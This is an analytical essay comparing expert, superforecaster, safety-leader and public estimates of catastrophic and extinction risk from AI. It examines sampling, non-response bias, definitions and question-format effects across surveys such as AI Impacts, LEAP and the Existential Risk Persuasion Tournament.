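In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) pointed out that only the 29 highly cited authors were leading experts, while the largest group came from the specialised field of building general intelligence. That group was also the most eager to respond, and its members had attended events that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. Without that group, the overall mean would have been about 12%.

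The first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, avoided this problem by inviting researchers who had published at major conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) also used a stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence, which required machines to beat people at all tasks and at lower cost. The median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% both in 2016 and in 2022, when 738 people took part.

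Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, respondents brought forward the date by which they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence from 2060 to 2047. But the median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome did not change, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. AI Impacts added four venues in 2023, but this probably doesn't explain the fall, because respondents from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as the full group.

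### The 85% who did not answer

Published survey figures are too high if the researchers who don't respond are less worried than those who do. Statisticians call this non-response bias. A reader commenting on Grace's (2024) *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* suspected it had this problem, arguing that many AI researchers do not seem very concerned about the risks and may never have opened the survey.

Some researchers have refused to answer surveys because of their opinions. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 AI Impacts questions and declined, as he explained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024). Two well-known refusals are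 not enough to estimate how common this is.

One of Grace's replies is that a 15% response rate is normal for such a large survey. In an analysis of 199 surveys, the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for those with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. This shows that AI Impacts recruited competently, but a survey with a normal response rate can still have a biased sample.

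She also argues that few people could have left because of the questions about extinction. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything. They could have seen at most the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Even if those who stopped partway had all been the least worried, the medians would still have been 5%. This is a good answer to the claim that sceptics dropped out halfway, but it doesn't account for people who never opened the email.

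Her best evidence comes from a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10% said "a great deal". The median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 9% among those who had thought about it a lot and 5% among those who had thought about it "very little" or "a little", the same as for the whole group. If people who already feared AI had been more likely to take the survey and had pushed up the overall median, the median among those who had thought little about the issue should have been lower than 5%.

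But this does not rule out bias in the other direction. A researcher who thinks the subject is silly may have deleted the invitation, while another who had never thought about it may have accepted the $50 and answered 5%. The survey would then include only the second researcher's opinion, though neither had given the subject much thought.

The team used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, had guessed in Scientific American that busy senior people would be missing. She was partly right, but their lower response rate seems to have made little difference. Of the highly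 cited authors who did respond, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents. Medians in industry and academia were the same. People who had studied in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond and gave a higher median, of 10%, so their underrepresentation would have made the results slightly too low.

These checks cover gender, region, seniority and type of employer, so they cannot show whether non-respondents with the same background hold different opinions. Among respondents, 42% gave less than a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If just over 51% of non-respondents would have done so, the median for everyone contacted would fall below 5%. Nothing AI Impacts measured rules out that difference of only nine percentage points between the two groups.

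The finding that many researchers see a serious risk is much more robust. About 1,000 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Even if non-respondents were only half as likely to do so, the share among everyone contacted would still be about 22%.

Other surveys also suggest that the typical estimate may be lower than 5%, but that a large minority of researchers takes the danger seriously. Grace and colleagues report that in 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers from two of the same conferences about the same five outcomes. About 20% responded, and their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

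Non-response bias is difficult to measure directly. Müller and Bostrom personally emailed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to press them for a reply, but only three more responded. They compared these replies with the earlier ones only on when advanced AI would arrive. Grace has suggested paying some people much more than $50 to see whether the extra respondents answer differently. If the extra respondents were less worried, AI Impacts could estimate how far off its published figures were.

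### Objections to the questions and the people who asked them

Dietterich complained that many of the questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and in particular that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts. The question about five long-run outcomes did require this assumption, and anyone quoting its 5% median should say so. The three extinction questions were about future AI advances and did not require it. Their means were higher, so the assumption cannot explain why the respondents looked worried.

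Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the survey and later regretted it. He objected that the extinction questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction, what it would be able to do or when. His criticism is sound, because one person who answered 5% may have been thinking of an engineered virus and another of a slow loss of political power, and readers cannot tell which from the results.

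Grace accepts part of this, saying it is unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction and that some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments. News headlines that gave a 5% chance of AI "wiping out humanity" overstated the result, because the questions also covered permanent disempowerment.

Other critics point out that AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Grace replies that she could easily find money for this work without pleasing anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. She says it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias in order to introduce it elsewhere.

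The questions and anonymised answers are public, so outsiders can check for manipulation, and the critics have not shown any. Funding can still influence which surveys exist, because funders who worry about extinction will pay for surveys about it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, told Scientific American that some people in AI feel the focus on extinction comes at the expense of other problems. Grace replies that researchers' views on extinction deserve at least one survey. That seems reasonable, provided nobody treats the survey as a complete picture of what researchers care about.

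Mitchell also objected to the choice of venues, which left out the main AI ethics conferences. Researchers who publish there might well have different views. The results describe people who publish at the six chosen venues, so the term "AI researchers" is slightly too broad.

A final criticism is that knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at predicting its effects. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had done a careful risk analysis, and the median time of 16 minutes for the whole survey left little time to do one while answering. Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable and often inconsistent, but she defends asking for them, partly because people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. That claim would be reassuring if it were true, but the survey responses contradict it. Even a poor forecast can be evidence of what the forecaster believes.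 But inferring "there is a 5% chance" from "many researchers believe there is a 5% chance" requires separate evidence of good judgement, which the survey does not provide.

### A larger survey with a different question

In summer 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed AI researchers with public funding from UK Research and Innovation. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025) first reported the results. A later paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), focuses on risk. It argues that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are.

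The team emailed 99,516 authors randomly selected from AI papers on a public website where researchers post their work. This reached a wider group than the AI Impacts survey, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The team offered no payment. 7,595 people started the survey, 5,318 finished it, and the final analysis covered 4,260.

Grace compares the UCL survey's 4% response rate with her own 15%, but she counts the two differently. The 4% includes only the answers that the UCL team analysed, while the 15% includes everyone who answered at least one AI Impacts question. Counting only people who finished, the rates are about 5% and 14%. The AI Impacts rate is still considerably higher, and AI Impacts also tried to measure non-response bias. O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the UCL survey, say only that they assume some self-selection. Anyone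 who rejects the AI Impacts results because too few people answered has even more reason to be careful with the UCL results.

The UCL team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. A researcher sorted 3,718 answers by hand, assigning each to up to three categories. Malicious use was the most common worry at 11%, followed by misuse at 10%, misinformation at 9% and jobs at 7%. Only 3% named existential risk. In a separate question, 87% said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% said the risks are greater.

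*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam, 2025) answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not". That conclusion is too strong, because the survey question asked for people's single greatest worry, and someone can be concerned about several things. Karanam, who did most of the team's sorting, also writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI.

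The 3% for existential risk also looks small because related fears were counted in separate categories. Another 4% of answers were about alignment and control, 2% about advanced AI, 2% about unspecified safety fears and 1% about human disempowerment. Adding these to existential risk gives at most 12%, and probably less, since one answer could be in several categories. Some answers about malicious use may also have concerned catastrophic weapons, but many worries about alignment are about ordinary mistakes, such as a badly designed system making medical decisions. The share of respondents whose main fear was a catastrophe is therefore uncertain, but it was clearly a minority.

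This is compatible with what AI Impacts found. A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI eventually causes human extinction and a 95% chance that it floods the next election with fake videos. She could honestly answer "5%" to AI Impacts and "misinformation" to UCL. Misinformation was also the most widely shared concern among the scenarios AI Impacts listed.

The UCL team also asked whether AGI is inevitable, without defining the term. About half of respondents agreed and a quarter disagreed. Even among those who thought it inevitable, only 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. The survey does not show how likely respondents think AGI's most extreme dangers are.

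## How do estimates differ between groups of experts?

AI Impacts contacted thousands of researchers for a survey that took a few minutes. Forecasting studies recruit fewer people, define the questions more precisely and ask for written reasons. They also ask several groups the same questions, which shows where AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public disagree.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

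The newest broad study is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 and collects forecasts from its members every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public. Many of the experts are senior academics, including 54 of the economists. But only 20 of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

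In the ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, members estimated the chance that AI directly causes a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills over 10% of humanity within five years. They gave estimates for two scenarios. In one, AI progresses slowly and is still only a capable assistant by 2030. In the other, it progresses rapidly and can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

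The median expert put the risk at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress was slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if it was rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 estimate increases more than twelvefold.

The 2% and 10% answers each assume a particular level of progress, so neither is an overall estimate. An expert who gave both, and an answer in between for moderate progress, would have an overall estimate between 2% and 10%, depending on how likely they thought each level of progress was.

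LEAP's early results did not provide those likelihoods, although the institute first reported that experts gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance. Panel members had instead estimated what share of the panel would say in December 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched reality. A member could answer 23% while being certain that most of the panel would not choose that scenario. The institute corrected its wording after readers noticed the discrepancy.

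The institute also divided each expert's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by their estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from any cause. The median share for AI was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Some of the disagreement was over how to classify a disaster. For example, two experts could expect the same engineered pandemic but disagree about whether AI would be the cause. Experts who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming part of every route to catastrophe, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks of their own.

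Members also estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Superforecasters were also the most optimistic about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. In the previous round, 69.8% of them expected a positive effect, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). These answers are compatible, since a technology powerful enough to do a lot of good could easily cause one such event.

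Experts' professions made little difference to their forecasts of AI progress. In LEAP's first three rounds, the institute compared the professions in pairs on each question and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%), when chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists were less sceptical than people often assume, and industry members were not unusually optimistic. Those rounds did not cover catastrophe, so they don't show whether the professions agree about it.

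Opinions varied widely within the expert group. A quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up at least half of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected 10% or less. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

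### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The same institute had already compared experts with superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute counts 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar's article on the AI results, written with the institute, swaps these two numbers, but its table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions. The experts specialised in several dangers, and only about 30 specialised in AI.

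The tournament had four stages. Participants made their own forecasts, then revised them in mixed teams of experts and superforecasters. They had to explain their forecasts in detail, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to score the forecasts, so they used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and the most accurate predictors got the highest scores. Hadshar reports some evidence that people who predict others' answers well also make more accurate short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether this holds for forecasts for 2100.

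In the tournament, extinction meant the human population falling below 5,000. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause this by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a global catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. The relative gap was larger for a catastrophe by 2030, where the AI experts' estimate of 0.35% was 35 times the superforecasters' 0.01%.

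Superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% compared with 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction (0.38% compared with 0.074%). Despite the superforecasters' low estimates for AI, both groups gave it the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers.

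Few people changed their minds during the tournament, even among the most active participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The tournament was supposed to bring the two groups closer together, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill should have let them converge on good predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a still larger gap in a later project with 22 people who disagreed about AI, with estimates of 20% and 0.12%.

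Some participants blamed the format in comments on the institute's announcement. One said they often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the original reasoning by the time it came. The same person found other people's notes hasty and hard to follow, and never got to know a team of "mostly anonymous usernames". Another would have liked calls to discuss the disagreements properly.

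Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the disagreement may have persisted because people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, which is easier when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. If they had revised their beliefs in proportion to the evidence, four months of discussion should have brought their estimates closer together. In support of this explanation, the researchers found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

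That pattern could also arise if these people expect the danger to begin with superintelligence, decades from now. They would then give ordinary answers about the next few years and extreme ones about 2100. But that expectation does not explain why they also overestimated how worried other participants were about AI in the long run.

Among both AI experts and superforecasters, the people who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of risk. In the top fifth, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24% for AI experts and 0.088% for superforecasters. This is only weak evidence for the lower numbers, because the top fifth of AI experts was just five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts with each other,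 so they may have known what their friends would say. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the short-range questions that have resolved so far, and that both underestimated AI progress.

### AI safety leaders

People who work on reducing these risks give much higher estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees to estimate the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". They published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them.

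The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

The question did not mention AI, so the 25% also includes other causes. One respondent thought full extinction would be fairly hard to cause, and was mostly thinking of the indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses.

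Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One did not count a future in which people's considered preferences still have a major influence, even if today's humans are gone. Another asked how much control most of us have over our time even now. A third put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Some of the spread between 5% and 95% therefore comes from respondents interpreting the question differently.

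### Differences of definition and differences of opinion

The table gives the main estimates. The LEAP samples are the size of each group when the panel started.

| Population | Date | Sample | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | May–June 2026 | Over 300 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | May–June 2026 | Over 300 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 10% |
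| Tournament AI experts | 2022 | 30 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | 88 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts | 2022 | 29 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | 88 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI Impacts researchers | 2023 | 655 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI | Within 100 years | 5% |
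| Safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | Over 300 | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |
| LEAP superforecasters | May–June 2026 | 60 | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 70% |
| LEAP public | May–June 2026 | 1,400 | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 35% |

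In the tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters'. Both groups answered the same questions, with the same definitions and deadlines, during the same months, so the gap is a real difference of opinion.

Comparing estimates for different outcomes could hide this gap. The AI experts gave 3% for extinction and the superforecasters gave 2.13% for a global catastrophe, so describing both figures as "the risk of an AI disaster" would make the groups seem to almost agree. Within each group, the estimate for a catastrophe was between four and six times the estimate for extinction.

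The safety leaders' median of 25% is about eight times the tournament experts' 3%, partly because the two groups answered different questions. The safety leaders' estimates covered every cause of extinction. When the tournament's experts did the same, their median was 6%, which reduces the difference to about four times. The safety leaders also included permanent disempowerment, which the tournament left out. Nobody knows how much lower the safety leaders' median would have been without it, though estimates from people like the respondent who put extinction below 10% would probably have fallen a lot.

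AI Impacts' 100-year question is closer to the safety leaders' question because it also covered both extinction and disempowerment. It counted only disasters caused by AI, which would lower the estimates, but it allowed about 25 more years for them to happen, which would raise the estimates. The median was still 5%, compared with 25% among the safety leaders. Most of this gap probably comes from differences between the respondents, although AI also advanced a great deal between late 2023 and early 2026.

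### Expectations about AI progress

Some groups worry more because they expect powerful AI sooner. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report that 91% of Anthropic staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The survey, conducted by Anthropic, did not ask about the chance of a catastrophe. It took place in August 2026 and covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 US adults, according to a Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

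The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but staff expected that by 2030 it would be able to do the work in 75% of their working hours, on average, compared with 28% for employed US adults. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The researchers concluded that staff and the public have similar ideas about how AI affects the job market but different experiences of what it can do.

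The same could be true of catastrophic risk. Suppose an Anthropic employee gives rapid progress a 90% chance, a member of the public gives it 40%, and both accept the LEAP median risk estimates of 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress. If we ignore moderate progress, the employee's overall risk estimate would be 9.2% and the other person's 5.2%.

The tournament's follow-up survey suggests that expectations about progress explain only part of the gap between its two groups, who also disagreed about what would happen after AGI arrived. The organisers asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, defining it as AI that can cheaply and fully replace human labour or that transforms the world just as profoundly. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times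 the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

The gap was much smaller when the deadline was 2200 instead of 2100, with medians of 3% for superforecasters and 7% for AI experts. Many superforecasters seem to think extinction is possible but would take longer. These comparisons are rough because only 23 AI experts answered the follow-up questions, and the questions asked about human extinction from any cause, not just AI.

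Safety leaders and LEAP's experts also expect AGI at very different times. The median safety leader gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. The median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they do, a 50% chance that they will agree by 2050. A forecaster who gave both answers would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 40%.

The definitions of AGI also differed. The safety leaders' definition was AI that could automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, but the AI must outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Several safety leaders said they would have given earlier dates if the question had left out physical jobs, so using the same definition for both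 groups might have widened the gap.

Among the safety leaders, those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

### How people come to be in each group

A survey of safety leaders will find few low estimates, because people who worry about AI risk are more likely to choose that work. The leaders may still be right, since some may have joined the field because they understood the evidence early. But we cannot infer from their median what a typical well-informed person would conclude from the same evidence.

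The summit's guest list narrowed the group further. One critic thought the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another worried that the organisers had left out important critics, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. Including more campaigners would probably have raised the median, while including more academics would probably have lowered it.

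Self-selection also affected the tournament, which advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already worry about AI. The advertisement, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked interested readers to fill in a form about their views on existential risk. Among participants, 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup. The gap between the two groups' estimates may therefore partly reflect involvement in that movement, as well as differences in AI knowledge and forecasting skill.

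According to one commenter on the institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The commenter suggested that the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone, because spending months forecasting the end of the world is an odd thing for a busy academic to do. This is a guess, but the organisers could test it by giving participants a personality questionnaire or recruiting academics from unrelated fields for comparison.

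LEAP's results also suggest that estimates depend heavily on which experts are recruited. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts put the risk of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 12% without assuming rapid progress. In 2026, LEAP's experts gave only 10%, even though their estimate assumed rapid progress and AI had advanced enormously since 2022. The most likely explanation is that LEAP recruited a broader group, with many economists and policy specialists, although the tournament's median came from only 30 people and could also have been high by chance.

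LEAP has its own selection effects. Its members have agreed to answer questions about AI every month for three years, and people who find the subject silly are unlikely to sign up for that. Its public sample consists largely of people who were especially engaged in earlier studies. The institute weights their answers to match the US population, but weighting cannot correct for their greater interest in forecasting.

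Superforecasters are chosen for their track records on events up to about two years away. On most questions of that kind, it is usually safe to predict that nothing dramatic will happen, so the selection may favour people who are slow to predict upheaval. That tendency would make their forecasts less accurate if AI causes drastic change.

But forecasters with good records do not always give low estimates. Another commenter on the tournament pointed out that Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with excellent results in recent competitions, was more worried about AI than the typical superforecaster. The team gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, if no other catastrophe comes first. The commenter warned against reading much into so few examples, partly because the team's estimate could reflect its social circle as easily as its skill.

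## How much does the answer depend on how the question is asked?

Changing the answer format can shift an estimate much more than asking the public instead of experts. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 5%. It later showed the same group the odds of some familiar events and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median answer was then 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

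### One group, two answers

The institute published both results in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, its 2023 report on the tournament. Ezra Karger, its research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the institute found the respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They came largely from the UK and the US, according to an article Bridget Williams wrote with the institute.

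When the graduates answered in percentages, their estimates were similar to the specialists'. They gave AI a 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. Karger first thought the institute could have skipped the specialists and "just asked random people on the internet".

In the follow-up, respondents first saw ten known probabilities, including the chance of a coin landing tails (1 in 2), of dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and of a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then gave the probability of each disaster by filling in X in a "1-in-X" chance.

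| Risk by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction from AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

In a world of eight billion people, a 2% risk means 160 million expected deaths, and a risk of 1 in 30 million means about 270. A government would reorganise its whole AI policy if it believed the first number, but would have more urgent priorities if it believed the second.

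But the median for AI hardly changed relative to the median for all causes, going from 40% of it in the first format to 50% in the second. The respondents seem to have had a fairly stable view of how AI compares with other dangers, but very little idea what probability to give any of them.

### Why the answers moved

The follow-up both changed the answer format and added examples, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. A commenter on the institute's announcement proposed separating the two effects. One group would answer in percentages after seeing examples with tiny percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. Another would answer as "1 in X" after seeing only common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident over a lifetime (1 in 100).

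The format probably matters somewhat by itself. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%". Someone who wants to express a slight danger might therefore choose a lower probability when answering in the "1 in X" format. That could explain a modest gap, but hardly a factor of 750,000.

Rounding could explain more of it. People asked for a percentage may answer in whole numbers, and the smallest above zero is 1%. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million would have to type 0.0001%, and rounding up to 1% would overstate their belief by a factor of 10,000. In a US poll by the research group Rethink Priorities, the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, even though the median was about 15%. Some of the people who answered 1% may have meant one in a hundred,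 and others "almost certainly not".

People also use much larger numbers to mean "small". Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. By his account, she told a *New York Times* podcast that she was optimistic about the risk of AI causing extinction, and when the interviewer asked whether that meant zero, she said it was maybe 15%.

The examples may have lowered answers through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. When the institute tested this by removing the lowest examples from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. Karger was unsure whether they were badly calibrated or were trying to say that extinction was less likely than anything on the list, which would make their answers a ranking rather than probability estimates.

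Examples can also give people information they need. Karger demonstrated this by asking Rodriguez for the chance that someone in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that lightning kills about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings are probably deadlier and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000, so her first guess was at least 20 times too low. People rarely need to distinguish one in ten thousand from one in a million in daily life, and Karger thinks most can't do it without help.

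The graduates' answer of 1 in 15 million is therefore not necessarily closer to their true belief than their answer of 5%, and both could be badly wrong. To find out which formats work best, the institute has been testing them on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning. In September 2024 Karger said that some formats had done better than others in early results from a few hundred people, but he did not yet know whether that would hold up.

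### Would experts change their answers too?

When Karger spoke to Rodriguez, the institute had not tried the "1 in X" question on superforecasters or AI experts. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in these groups, because most of the experts had already thought about these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The tournament gives some support to the second reason. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, so they were willing to give very small percentages.

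A critic replied that a much smaller effect could still be enormous. If the new format lowered the superforecasters' estimate a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold, the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 would become about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' 3% would become about 1 in 330,000. The experts would then be slightly less worried than the superforecasters, and the tournament's best-known result would disappear. This is hypothetical, but nobody has done the experiment that would rule it out.

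The dates AI researchers predict depend on how the question is worded. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that in the 2016 survey, some respondents named the year by which an event would have a given chance of happening, such as 50%, while others gave the probability that it would happen within a set number of years. Both kinds of answer are points on the same curve of probability over time, so they should be consistent, but they differed on every prediction the team asked for. The team averaged the results from the two versions. In the 2023 survey, the median date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people was 2047 when the question was about every task and 2116 when it was about every occupation, although an occupation is arguably just a set of tasks.

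AI Impacts, which ran those surveys, has responded to the suggestion that its respondents say 5% when they mean something far smaller. It points out that the median was 5% in three of the four versions of its question about extinction or similar outcomes, and 10% in the other. This rules out the result depending on one peculiar phrase. But every version asked for a percentage, so we can't tell from them what would happen with another format. The median was also 5% both for a disaster within 100 years and for one at any time, although the first should be less likely unless respondents expect all the danger to come this century. They may expect that, or 5% may simply be a convenient number for a small but serious risk.

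Katja Grace, who leads the survey, has better arguments that rounding does not explain the median of 5%. Someone who believed 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. She accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers may stand for tiny fractions, but correcting them would not change the median. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of respondents also gave at least 10%, and it would be strange if they had all meant something minuscule. Khan's 15% shows that this can happen, but it is only one case.

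Grace adds that people who think about the subject for longer should come across other rare events and lower their estimates. In her survey, though, those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or slightly higher answers. This supports the estimates only somewhat, because people who find the danger plausible are more likely to keep thinking about it. The most natural interpretation is that many AI researchers do see a substantial risk, but that their answers are much too coarse to distinguish 2% from 5%.

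### When a percentage is not a probability

The LEAP panel's 23% for rapid AI progress had a different problem. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of the panel would pick that scenario in 2030, then reported the average answer as a probability. It did the same with the 28% for slow progress.

A share of votes is not a probability. If a pollster predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be 90%. In the same way, consider a panel member who gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 10% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The share she should predict, on average, is

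0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, or 26%.

Another member might be sure that progress will be moderate, and so give rapid progress a probability of zero, but still expect about a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. He would give nearly the same answer, so nobody can infer a member's own belief from the share he predicts.

The institute's correction fixed the description of the question but not the answers. The question, with its accounts of slow, moderate and rapid progress, took up more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster later admitted giving a personal probability instead of a predicted share. Others probably did the same, so the 23% likely mixes the two.

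The institute asked the odd question because it wants to score its panel's accuracy. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but anyone can count votes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had argued for adding measures of this kind to ordinary accuracy scores. One critic suggested asking members first for their own probability of each scenario, and then for a prediction about the panel that the institute can score. This would make a long survey longer, but readers would learn what the experts believe. The critic accepted that the mistake concerned only one of 18 questions and did not invalidate the rest of the report.

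### Combining the answers

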